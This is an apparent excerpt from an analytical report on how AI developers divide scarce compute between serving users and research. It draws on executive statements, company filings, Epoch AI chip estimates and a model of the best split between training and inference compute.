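Most of the chips that serve users could also generate rollouts or run small experiments, so developers have to choose between these uses when chips are short. According to premise P3, they put users first. Executives have discussed this choice many times since 2025. Those at OpenAI have mostly said that research comes first, except during sudden surges in demand, while statements from other companies are more mixed.

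### OpenAI's list and what it leaves out

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, subscribers complained about tighter usage limits and the loss of older models. Altman responded with a list of priorities for compute, which The Stack reported on 12 August. Paying ChatGPT users came first, and he promised them more total usage than they had before GPT-5. API customers came second, up to the capacity already set aside for them. Free users came third, and new API demand came last.

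Altman's list ranked groups of customers against each other without saying whether OpenAI would take chips from research to serve any of them, so it doesn't show that OpenAI puts users before research. He was also writing to annoyed subscribers, who wanted to hear about their limits rather than the next training run. Within a week he was predicting that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). Needing that much money gives him a reason to describe demand as greater than supply.

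In an interview published that October by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Altman said that when products and research compete for chips, OpenAI almost always favours research, although research sometimes gives up some chips for a while when a new feature becomes hugely popular. This had happened in the spring, when OpenAI borrowed compute from research and slowed down other features to keep up with demand for ChatGPT's new image generator, Altman told Bloomberg.

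The loan is the clearest case of P3 in OpenAI's own words, but it was a response to a surge, and Altman described it as an exception.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the podcaster Matthew Berman in the same autumn that Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, set the overall split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided up the research portion, and a small team moved chips around as projects ended. A senior person has to approve a change in the split, so a busy day on ChatGPT doesn't automatically take chips from research.

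### Disputes inside OpenAI's research division

Several senior researchers had left OpenAI by early 2026, and some people close to them blamed the company's focus on ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that explanation and said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which carried a Financial Times report.

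Chen was defending his division in public, and his statement is hard to check. If "our compute" means all of OpenAI's compute, this kind of research alone took more than half of it, whereas Epoch AI estimates that all research took about half in 2025. If he meant only the research division's compute, his statement doesn't show how OpenAI divided compute between research and users.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, was one of those who left. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data, and people close to him said the leadership refused his requests for more computing power and staff, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. The dispute ended in a standoff with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, whose job was to divide compute among research projects, so the chips Tworek wanted may well have gone to other researchers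 rather than to users. Another person familiar with the company's research told the Financial Times that original work was hard to do there, and that life outside the central teams was "increasingly political".

If so, OpenAI could protect research as a whole while unusual research projects got too few chips. Chen and Pachocki evidently also saw some need to protect research, since the description of their September 2025 interview, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), lists how to "protect fundamental research inside a product company" among its topics.

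### Sora and Astra

OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in 2026. Brockman explained the decision to Kantrowitz around April in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI's top two products were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that the company wouldn't have enough compute even for those two. He added that deciding how to allocate compute was getting more painful over time.

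OpenAI took a product away from users when it closed Sora, but that doesn't show it gave research a larger share of its chips. Sora's models were built differently from the GPT series, so OpenAI had to support two lines of research as well as two kinds of serving. Brockman said the company was continuing the Sora research for use in robotics. He didn't say whether the freed chips went to training GPT models or to running them.

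By September, OpenAI had trained a new model, Astra, its first to use more than 100,000 GPUs, Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He also said the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to cut products such as Sora. Both remarks fit Altman's rule that research comes first, but they don't show whether Astra would have been larger, or finished sooner, if OpenAI had had fewer users to serve.

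Brockman also described how serving users can limit training without taking chips from it. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI used to concentrate on what pretraining could achieve, but over the previous two years had begun to weigh the cost of running the finished model as well. The model has to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning and serve the public, so "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could". A developer with plenty of training chips might therefore choose a smaller model because it expects many users, though a smaller model also makes reinforcement learning cheaper.

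### Buying more instead of choosing

OpenAI has also responded to the shortage by buying as much compute as it can. Brockman recalled that when ChatGPT launched, his team asked him how much to buy and he replied "All of it", according to a transcript on Versolexis. In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), an April 2026 interview, he told an audience at the venture capital firm Sequoia that OpenAI buys compute and resells it at a margin, and can keep expanding while the margin is positive. This rule helps decide how many chips to buy for serving users, but not how many research should get, because no customer pays for a training run when it happens.

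In June Brockman predicted that the world would never have enough compute to meet demand (Big Technology, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*). He estimated that only 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. His prediction may prove right, but it also helped to justify heavy spending. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) had put its commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion, against yearly revenue of about $13 billion.

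Friar also avoids ranking research against users in her August 2026 essay. She wrote that OpenAI uses "premium systems where capability matters most" and looks for efficiency where scale and cost matter more. That could mean the best chips go to training, but they might also run a demanding customer's agent. She presents revenue growth as what funds research, so in her account research and serving users aren't really rivals.

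### Amodei's caution and Anthropic's purchases

Amodei has mostly talked about how many chips to buy. He said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and Axios reports that he had signalled he would rather lose customers in the short term than overbuy. He has described OpenAI's approach to spending as "YOLOing" (roughly, reckless). These remarks also served Anthropic's interests by presenting it to investors as the disciplined company.

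If a developer buys chips cautiously and then gets more customers than it expected, it won't have enough for both users and research. Amodei's remark suggests that the customers would go short, which would contradict P3. Anthropic did limit its users at busy times in the spring of 2026, but a source told Axios that it also scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs. Anthropic could have moved training out of the busiest hours and still had too few chips for everyone who wanted to use Claude. Moving a training job from afternoon to night does little harm to research, provided the chips are available for it at night.

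By November Anthropic was buying less cautiously, choosing to pay too much for chips rather than lose customers. Its amended prospectus put its commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and gave expensive short-term compute as one of the two main reasons.

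Anthropic's revenue had grown so much that this isn't quite a reversal. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. By Fortune's figures, OpenAI's commitments in November 2025 equalled more than a century of its revenue at the time. Amodei could have kept the same rule about risk and still bought far more compute, because he expected far more customers.

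Anthropic describes its needs in the prospectus without ranking them. It writes that its ability "to develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on enormous and growing amounts of compute, a passage that Forlini quotes. Two of its stated aims pull in opposite directions:

- It wants to keep raising its revenue per dollar of compute, which was a little over two dollars in the second quarter. The quickest way to do that is to move chips from research to paying customers, because research earns nothing that quarter.
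- It wants AI to take over more of the work of improving AI, which it calls "closing the loop". It warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document. That requires a great deal of research compute.

A company's claims in a prospectus deserve more weight than its claims on a podcast, because it can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus. But companies also list a wide range of possible risks there for legal protection, so a warning that compute might run short is weak evidence of an actual shortage.

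### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the most specific order of priorities on the company's January 2026 earnings call. Microsoft's own products, such as its office assistant and GitHub Copilot, get new chips first. Research and product development come next, and customers of its cloud service, Azure, get what remains. She said that if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that arrived in the previous two quarters, Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent, rather than the 39 percent it reported.

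Hood was speaking to investors who wanted faster growth from Azure, so it helped her to present the shortfall as a decision to invest elsewhere. Still, her order of priorities shows a problem with P3, because "users" includes both the people who use Microsoft's own products, whom she ranks above research, and the companies that rent its chips, which she ranks below it. Some of those companies also train models, so withholding a chip from Azure may take it away from another company's research.

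Google's leaders have said less about whether users or research should get chips first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in February 2026 that hardware shortages were holding back both AI product releases and research, because researchers need many chips to test whether an idea works at scale. Pichai also said that month that capacity was the leadership's greatest worry, but neither said which use would get priority.

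Meanwhile, Google was renting more chips to Anthropic. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the amendment a week later. Google earns money from the contract and has invested in Anthropic, so it has reasons to rent out chips even if its own researchers are short of them. Much of the capacity will also arrive in later years. The growing contract is good evidence that Google doesn't reserve every available chip for its own laboratory, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's current training has suffered.

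### Why SpaceX rents clusters to its rivals

Between May and October 2026, SpaceX signed deals giving Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini. SpaceX could have used those chips to train its own Grok models.

SpaceX had trouble connecting the first cluster, Colossus 1, to its other sites, and apparently had no use for it worth more than the $15 billion a year it gets in rent. The 90-day notice period also lets SpaceX take the cluster back if its own researchers need it, so it gives up less than it would under a lease of several years.

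By renting chips to Anthropic, SpaceX helps a competitor build better models. SpaceX loses less from this if Anthropic could have found chips elsewhere, but it might not have in a shortage. SpaceX has put rental income ahead of competing to build the best model, at least for part of its fleet.

One complication is that Musk asked in December to rent GB300s for Grok's users so that he could train on the rest of Colossus 2. SpaceX would then be renting out large clusters to rivals while renting chips for its own users. Musk was trying to move users off the chips best suited to training, which is the reverse of P3, but he wasn't proposing to take back any chips from Anthropic.

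### Four possible rules

The statements and actions fit four rules to different degrees:

| Rule | Closest example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users first | OpenAI's loan of research chips in spring 2025; Anthropic's scheduling of training around peak hours | Altman called such loans an exception; Anthropic also limited users at peak hours |
| Research protected by a fixed share | Chen's claim that foundational research gets the majority | He gave no figure, and Altman and Simo could change the split |
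| Whatever earns most now | SpaceX's leases to Anthropic | Musk also wanted to keep part of Colossus 2 for training |
| Case by case | Microsoft's order of own products, research and then cloud customers | Hood described a standing order, though not how many chips each group gets |

None of these executives committed to a fixed share for research. OpenAI's statements come closest to a fifth rule, in which research teams have priority but lend chips to product teams in an emergency. If demand rises slowly, that rule protects a long training run better than a fixed share would, but the protection depends on how often leaders declare an emergency and how quickly research teams get their chips back. OpenAI hasn't published a record of either.

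These statements count against P3 as a general rule but support it for surges in demand lasting hours or weeks. They are weak evidence about the size of any loss to research. Almost every speaker was raising money, selling shares or renting out chips, and talk of a shortage helps with all three. Executives also have reason to assure both researchers and customers that their needs come first, and Altman did roughly that within three months.

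### The reasons for each choice

A developer that turns customers away loses revenue at once and may also lose what those customers would have spent later. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who had left. At that rate, a small customer who leaves today could have been spending far more next year.

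But customers also leave when a rival has a better model. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is weaker in the summer. If he is right about the models, Anthropic lost customers because too little of its research succeeded, even while it was buying extra compute.

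A rough calculation shows why the choice is hard. Suppose the invented developer has 1.0 million chips each for users and research, and moves 100,000 from users to research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's main scenario, research speeds up by 4.9 percent, and a model that was ten months away arrives about two weeks sooner. But the developer has a tenth less serving capacity for the nine and a half months until then. If revenue falls in proportion, it loses almost a month's revenue. To make that up in the two weeks gained, the new model would have to roughly triple the company's revenue as soon as it came out.

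On those assumptions, a developer interested only in near-term revenue would keep using the chips to serve customers. The result changes if the chips come from free users, who bring in little revenue at first, or if releasing a model two weeks before a rival wins customers who then stay for years. It changes even more if better models speed up later research, which Anthropic hopes to achieve by closing the loop.

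A developer's owners can also decide to give up revenue for research. Anthropic's founders will control 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters after the offering, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. New shareholders will therefore have little power to make it give more chips to paying customers.

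## What company accounts show about the split

Spending figures show that serving users took up a growing share of OpenAI's compute spending between 2024 and 2025, while that share appears to have fallen at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Both companies also spent more on research than before, so serving has crowded out research only at OpenAI, and only as a share of spending.

### Spending by use

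The research column below includes everything spent on developing models, of which final training runs are a minority.

| Developer | Period | Total compute | Research | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $7 billion | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | 29% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| OpenAI | 2026, planned | about $50 billion | not public | not public | not public |
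| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | more than half | under $3 billion | under 33% |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | not public | not public | not public |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $180 million | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $192 million | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

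The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the most reliable, because Epoch AI took them from the documents both companies published when they listed their shares in January 2026. They are also the least useful for this question, because they don't show what either company would do if customers and researchers wanted the same chips. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the period and MiniMax $53 million, and both spent several times their revenue on research compute. Serving took a small share because they had few paying customers compared with their research plans.

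OpenAI has not yet gone public, and its figures come mostly from press reports. The two amounts for 2024 add up to slightly more than the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI uses for cloud spending that year.

Nobody reported Anthropic's 2025 serving costs directly, so Epoch AI estimated them from the company's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the costs of providing the service. A 40 percent margin on $4.5 billion of revenue leaves $2.7 billion of costs, which Epoch AI treats as compute. These were projections from December 2025, but the prospectus supports them fairly well. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for the year and compute and infrastructure costs of $4.381 billion for the first nine months. If the total for the year was $6.8 billion, the last quarter cost $2.4 billion, which fits between the $2.0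 billion of the quarter before and the $3.4 billion of the quarter after.

For the first half of 2026, the table uses figures from Downing, who reports that most of the compute bill went to research. Much depends on the serving figure, which is an estimate.

### OpenAI's extra money went mostly to users

OpenAI's spending on serving roughly quadrupled in 2025, while its research spending rose by about 60 percent. About two thirds of the additional money went to serving. This share is a better test of P3 than the overall split because it reflects what the company did when it had more compute to allocate.

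This is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that OpenAI almost always favours research. He could still be right about disputes over particular chips, because if OpenAI ordered most of the new chips for ChatGPT, its researchers never competed for them.

Epoch AI reports that Brockman testified OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but the company hasn't published how much will go to research. Research spending would fall below its 2025 level only if other uses took more than 84 percent of that budget. Chip rents have since risen, so a dollar may buy less compute than in 2025. If it bought half as much, research would get less compute than in 2025 if other uses took more than 68 percent of the budget. Assuming half is probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, which protect it from much of the rise.

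### How Anthropic's serving share could fall

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, only 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. In 2025, serving cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the company spent on compute for all purposes, so serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue.

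The serving share depends on three numbers. If R is revenue, C is the total compute bill and m is the margin after paying for serving compute, then

$$\text{serving share} = \frac{(1 - m)\,R}{C}$$

In the first half of 2026, serving took less than a third of the bill only if the margin was above 82 percent, and less than half only if it was above 72.5 percent. Palazzolo's figure of 85 percent, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, would exceed both thresholds. If that is the margin after paying for serving compute over the whole half-year, serving cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the bill, in line with Downing's estimate.

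Sina's *Anthropic单季营收115亿美元利润转正，毛利率超70%靠什么实现？* (2026), a weaker source published two months before the prospectus, put the margin on inference at more than 70 percent. That is consistent with 85 percent, but at exactly 70 percent, serving would have taken 55 percent of the half-year's bill, and Anthropic's split would look much like OpenAI's. The finding that most of Anthropic's compute went to research therefore depends heavily on the inference margin and how it is defined.

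If Downing is right, Anthropic's additional compute spending went mainly to research, unlike OpenAI's. Anthropic spent about $5.5 billion more on compute than in an average half of 2025, and less than 30 percent of the increase went to serving. Even if "most" means only slightly more than half, research received more in six months than in all of 2025.

The split could look quite different in the third quarter. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58 percent of revenue. If serving still cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue, the most that Downing's estimate allows for the first half, it made up about 31 percent of compute costs. But Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. If all of that was used to serve customers, serving made up at least 51 percent of compute costs.

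The higher figure could be right. Serving models cost at most $1.5 billion a quarter in the first half, and third-quarter revenue was about twice the quarterly average for that half. Doubling the serving cost and adding 60 percent for more expensive chips gives about $5 billion. Price cuts would push the cost up further, because customers used more compute for each dollar they paid. Anthropic estimated that the cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra.

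### Whether Anthropic's research crowded out its users

Anthropic capped its subscribers' use at busy times in the spring of 2026, during a half-year when it spent most of its compute on research. Both uses share the same chips, so it could presumably have relaxed the caps by moving more compute from research to customers. In this sense the reverse case holds, because research used chips that customers wanted.

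Users may have lost fairly little. If serving had kept its 2025 share of 40 percent, customers would have received at least $570 million more compute over the half-year, about a fifth more than they got. That might have been enough to avoid the peak-hour limits, but nobody outside the company knows how much demand went unmet.

The fall in the serving share is weaker evidence for the reverse case than it seems. Spending on serving was at most 2.2 times its half-year average for 2025, while revenue was seven times its own. Some of that gap must come from cheaper serving, through caching, better software or smaller models, unless customers were paying far more per token. If each token takes a third as much compute, customers can get twice as many tokens from a smaller share of a growing fleet. Users lose only if the company could have served them more and chose not to, and the evidence for that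 is its usage limits, not the serving share.

The half-year total also combines two different quarters. Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on compute in the first and $5.6 billion in the second, while revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. If serving cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue in both quarters, its share of compute spending rose from about 26 percent in the first, when the shortage was developing, to 38 percent in the second. That rise would fit a company that protected research at first and then gave customers a larger share of its compute. But if the cost fell from 25 cents to 16 as the models became more efficient, serving's share fell slightly, from about 35 percent to 32 percent.

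Some of the chips that subscribers wanted may have gone to other customers rather than to researchers. Sacra reports that customers who pay by usage brought in 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers 21 percent. The spring limits applied to subscriptions. A company short of chips and concerned only with revenue would also have restricted flat-fee users first, to keep serving those who paid by the token. The limits could therefore mean either that research had priority over all users or that the best-paying users had priority over the rest.

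Anthropic's purchases of short-term compute are some evidence that it doesn't strictly put research first. A company pays a premium for extra chips when it wants to avoid cutting compute for either research or users. If Anthropic had been willing to leave its users short of compute, it could have saved much of that money.

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence against P3 for the first half of 2026, and decent evidence that users had less compute than they wanted while research compute grew. They don't show that research cut users' compute below its 2025 level, because users' compute grew too.

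### Costs that can end up in the wrong category

All these shares depend on how the companies classify their costs, and a few plausible changes can move them substantially. The table starts from a serving share of one third, the highest that Downing's estimate allows for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and changes one assumption at a time to illustrate the size of the effect. The changed assumptions are not estimates of what Anthropic did.

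| Problem | Assumption | Serving share |
|---|---|---|
| Free users missing from serving costs | They cost a tenth as much as paying users | 37% |
| Staff use of models counted as research | Staff use as many tokens as Meta's | 33%, but true research is 1 point lower |
| Idle serving chips counted as research | 18 percent of serving chip-hours are idle | 41% |
| Chips that partners control | They do a quarter of the serving, and analysts leave them out | 27% |
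| Higher price for serving chips | They cost twice as much as research chips | 20% of chips |
| Higher price for research chips | They cost twice as much as serving chips | 50% of chips |

A developer can book the cost of serving free users as marketing, because some of them later pay. Counting only the cost of paid service then understates serving's share of compute. At Anthropic, free users would have to cost half as much as all paying customers to raise serving from a third of the bill to half, which seems unlikely for a company that sells mostly to businesses. The error could be much larger at OpenAI, whose products have about a billion users. If free users took a quarter of its serving compute in 2025, leaving them out would lower the serving share from 50 percent to about 37. Epoch AI probably avoids this error, because it calculates its figure by subtracting research from the total.

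**Staff use.** The account that covers research agents may also cover a lawyer's summaries or a salesperson's emails, but these are unlikely to matter much. At Anthropic's average price in late August, six months of token use at the rate of Meta's whole staff would come to about $530 million. The compute would have cost Anthropic less than a fifth of that, about 1 percent of its compute bill, and its staff is far smaller than Meta's. Research agents may use far more, but it is correct to count their compute as research.

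**Idle chips.** A company has to assign the cost of its reserved chips' idle hours to some category. If 18 percent of Anthropic's serving chip-hours were idle, as at DeepSeek, and it counted only the busy hours as serving, the chips it reserved for users would have made up 41 percent of its compute rather than 33 percent. With the much larger daily swing that Gao and colleagues took from Microsoft's traffic, the figure would be 56 percent. That is an extreme case, because a developer can use many of these idle hours for rollouts, which properly count as research.

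According to Epoch AI, Microsoft may have run OpenAI's models for its own customers on up to a quarter as many chips as OpenAI had in its fleet. Counting those chips would raise OpenAI's serving share in 2025 from about 50 to 60 percent. It makes more sense to leave them out here, because OpenAI couldn't have reassigned them. The case for including them has also weakened since April 2026, when OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from Microsoft's service.

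Anthropic pays for the chips behind its partners' services, so the table of spending includes their cost. Its partners received $360 million in 2025, reportedly about half of the gross margin on the sales they handled. Epoch AI infers that these sales were about $1 billion and used about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute. Excluding that compute lowers the serving share for 2025 from 40 to 33 percent. But $1 billion in sales implies a margin near the top of the range Epoch AI considers. At the 40 percent margin it uses elsewhere for the same year, the sales would be $1.8 billion, and the serving share would be about 28 percent after excluding the compute they used.

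**Prices.** The last and largest problem is that compute prices vary, so a share of spending can differ from the share of chips it buys. In the third quarter of 2026, short-term compute made up 51 percent of Anthropic's compute bill. If it cost twice as much per chip as compute under longer contracts, it provided only 34 percent of the chip-hours. Total spending rose 78 percent from the second quarter to the third, but at that price, and if the company had bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, chip-hours rose by only about a third. A jump in spending on customers could therefore mean that Anthropic bought extra compute for them when prices were high, without taking any from research.

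Several of these adjustments could apply together, and some would cancel out. Given them, serving could have taken half of Anthropic's chips in early 2026. A fall in the amount of research compute is much less plausible, because total compute grew so quickly.

### The split measured in chips

Epoch AI avoids the problem of prices by estimating how many chips each developer had. Its estimates cover research and serving together. The table uses the current version of Epoch AI's model.

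| Developer | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

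Epoch AI estimates each company's computing capacity from what the company has disclosed, which for OpenAI is its power capacity. It assumes that the power capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold slightly earlier, and divides that capacity by the power each type of chip needs in a server. It allows for a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figure included cooling and other building power. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

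Anthropic hasn't published its capacity, so Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Because a rival's figure may be unreliable, Epoch AI widens its uncertainty interval. It assumes that Trainium2 chips used about half of that power, and converts the total at about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Satellite and company evidence on Amazon's data centres is consistent with the estimate, since one Indiana campus built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents alone.

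The spending figures fit less well. Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but ended the year with about 74 percent as much power. Epoch AI suggests that many of Anthropic's chips arrived late in the year, or that Anthropic paid less for them because they were Amazon's and Google's own designs. The two companies may also account for their spending differently.

For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent company owns, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates the lab's share of the rest. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69 percent were running, and Google DeepMind used perhaps 46 percent of those. That share involves a lot of guesswork. The estimate for Meta's lab is at least as uncertain, ranging from a third to four fifths. The estimate for xAI is the most certain because SpaceX has published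 the number of chips at its main sites.

If each company divided its chips the way it divided its 2025 spending, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and the same number for serving, while Anthropic had about 720,000 for research and 470,000 for serving. OpenAI had nearly 50 percent more chips overall, but perhaps only 20 percent more for research. These estimates apply a full year's split to the chips each company had on a single day in December, so they would be wrong if either company's split had changed a lot by then.

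Even so, they make it very unlikely that research compute fell in 2025. Even if OpenAI had used all its chips for research at the end of 2024, serving would have had to take 78 percent of its much larger fleet a year later to keep research compute from growing. For Anthropic, the threshold is 82 percent.

No comparable split exists for Google. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a category that is mostly shared AI research but includes philanthropy and some legal and staff costs. Epoch AI estimates that if half of this paid for compute at Google's low costs, Google DeepMind had over a million H100-equivalents for research alone, a figure it says may be too high. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at Google DeepMind took about 40 percent of all Google's computing capacity, which comes to nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents when applied to the chips that were running. That would leave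 only about 200,000 of Epoch AI's estimated 1.58 million to run Gemini. Either at least one of the estimates is wrong or they measure different things.

xAI's research could have lost compute to SpaceX's leases instead of to Grok's users. By mid-2026, Epoch AI estimates, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 1.1 million were still available to its own laboratory after the lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. That is about 70 percent more than at the end of 2025. A further lease to Google was due to take about 280,000 from October, which would leave the laboratory with about 800,000 until SpaceX finished more of Colossus 2.

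## Whether serving pays for more training than it displaces

OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly had more chips for research at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, even though serving users occupied hundreds of thousands more chips than before. Premise P4 holds that, before the next training run begins, revenue from users doesn't fund enough new chips to replace those used to serve them. For Anthropic, this was probably true for a few months in 2026 and is probably false over a year or more. It is more likely to be true for all developers together, because they buy from the same suppliers.

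### The cheapest split between training and inference

Developers can often get equally good answers by training a model for longer, so that it needs less compute for each answer, or by training it less and having it do more work on each question. For instance, a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text can match a larger model that costs more to run. A weaker model can also make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one.

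Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* examines how this tradeoff affects a developer's compute budget. Suppose that ten times as much training compute lets a developer use a tenth as much inference compute at equal quality. A developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

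More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β saves a factor of 10^α in inference. If T and I are the developer's current training and inference compute, every split with the same quality costs

$$C(t) = 10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I$$

for some t, where a positive t means more training and less inference. If the current split is already the cheapest, a tiny step in either direction leaves the cost unchanged, so the slope of C at t = 0 is zero. That gives βT = αI, or

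$$\frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

When α and β are equal, half the compute should go to training. If ten times the training cuts the inference needed by a factor of 100, α is twice β and training should get two thirds. A developer in that position that splits 300 zettaFLOP evenly can raise training from 150 to 189, cut inference from 150 to 95, and deliver the same quality with a total of 283. If it started with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes would raise the total to 315.

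The even split wastes only about 6 percent in this example, so a developer loses little by misjudging the exchange rate. The best budgets differ tenfold only if α is ten times β or a tenth of it. The table shows the exchange rates for particular techniques, based on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson that Epoch AI reproduces. The last column applies the formula to the whole range of each technique, so it is only a rough average.

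| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Remove weights that matter little | 10-fold | 10-fold | 50% |
| Search more moves, in game-playing models | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Make repeated attempts, costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
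| Make repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

The derivation also works with money or chip time in place of FLOP. Decode uses chips less fully than pretraining, so equal budgets would mean fewer FLOP for inference than for training.

### What more users do to the training budget

Let V be the number of answers that a model will give before its developer retires it, and i the compute for each answer, so that I = V × i. If α and β are equal, keeping the quality constant means keeping T × i constant. Call that constant Q. The cheapest plan has T = V × i, and therefore

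$$T = \sqrt{QV}$$

A developer that expects to serve four times as many answers should train with twice as much compute. Each answer then needs half as much compute, so total inference compute doubles instead of quadrupling. If α is twice β, training compute should grow with the cube root of the number of answers, so serving four times as many calls for about 1.6 times as much training compute.

On this theory, expecting more users is a reason to train more. Some of the extra compute can go into training a smaller model for longer, which fits Brockman's remark that OpenAI doesn't make its models as big as it could.

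However, the developer in this example needs twice as many chips overall. If it has a fixed number K, it does best by maximizing T × i subject to T + V × i = K, which gives T = K/2 however many users there are. As users are added, each answer should get less compute, through shorter reasoning traces or a smaller model, and training should keep its half. A shortage alone is therefore not a reason to shrink training. The pressure on training comes from timing, since the model in service is already trained and the next one can't reduce the compute needed for this month's answers.

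### Where the theory's assumptions fail

The calculation covers one training run for one model. Most research compute goes to experiments, which may not reduce the compute needed for any particular answer, so OpenAI's roughly even split between research and serving in 2025 doesn't confirm the theory. Developers also replace their models often. If a model is used for six months instead of a year, it produces half as many answers, and the training compute it justifies falls by 29 percent.

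Epoch AI assumes that developers know how much people will use their models. Suppose the best plan for the forecast is 1 unit of compute for training and 1 for inference, but use turns out to be four times higher. The developer then needs 1 + 4 = 5 units. With a correct forecast, it would have used 2 units for training and 2 for inference, or 4 in total. Overestimating use fourfold also takes 25 percent more compute than necessary. That excess is modest if the developer can buy more chips, but a developer that planned for 2 units and needs 5 may not be able to get the other 3.

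Developers must also remain able to reduce inference compute by training more. Epoch AI thinks the most likely weakness in this argument is that the known techniques for doing so might run out, because a model can only get so small before its quality drops. After that point, more users need proportionally more inference and justify no extra training. Agents may reach that point sooner than chatbots, because better training can reduce the number of steps an agent takes but can't shorten the files it has to read.

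The calculation holds quality fixed, but a developer can lose its customers if a rival releases a better model. Competition therefore gives developers reason to train well past the point where costs are lowest.

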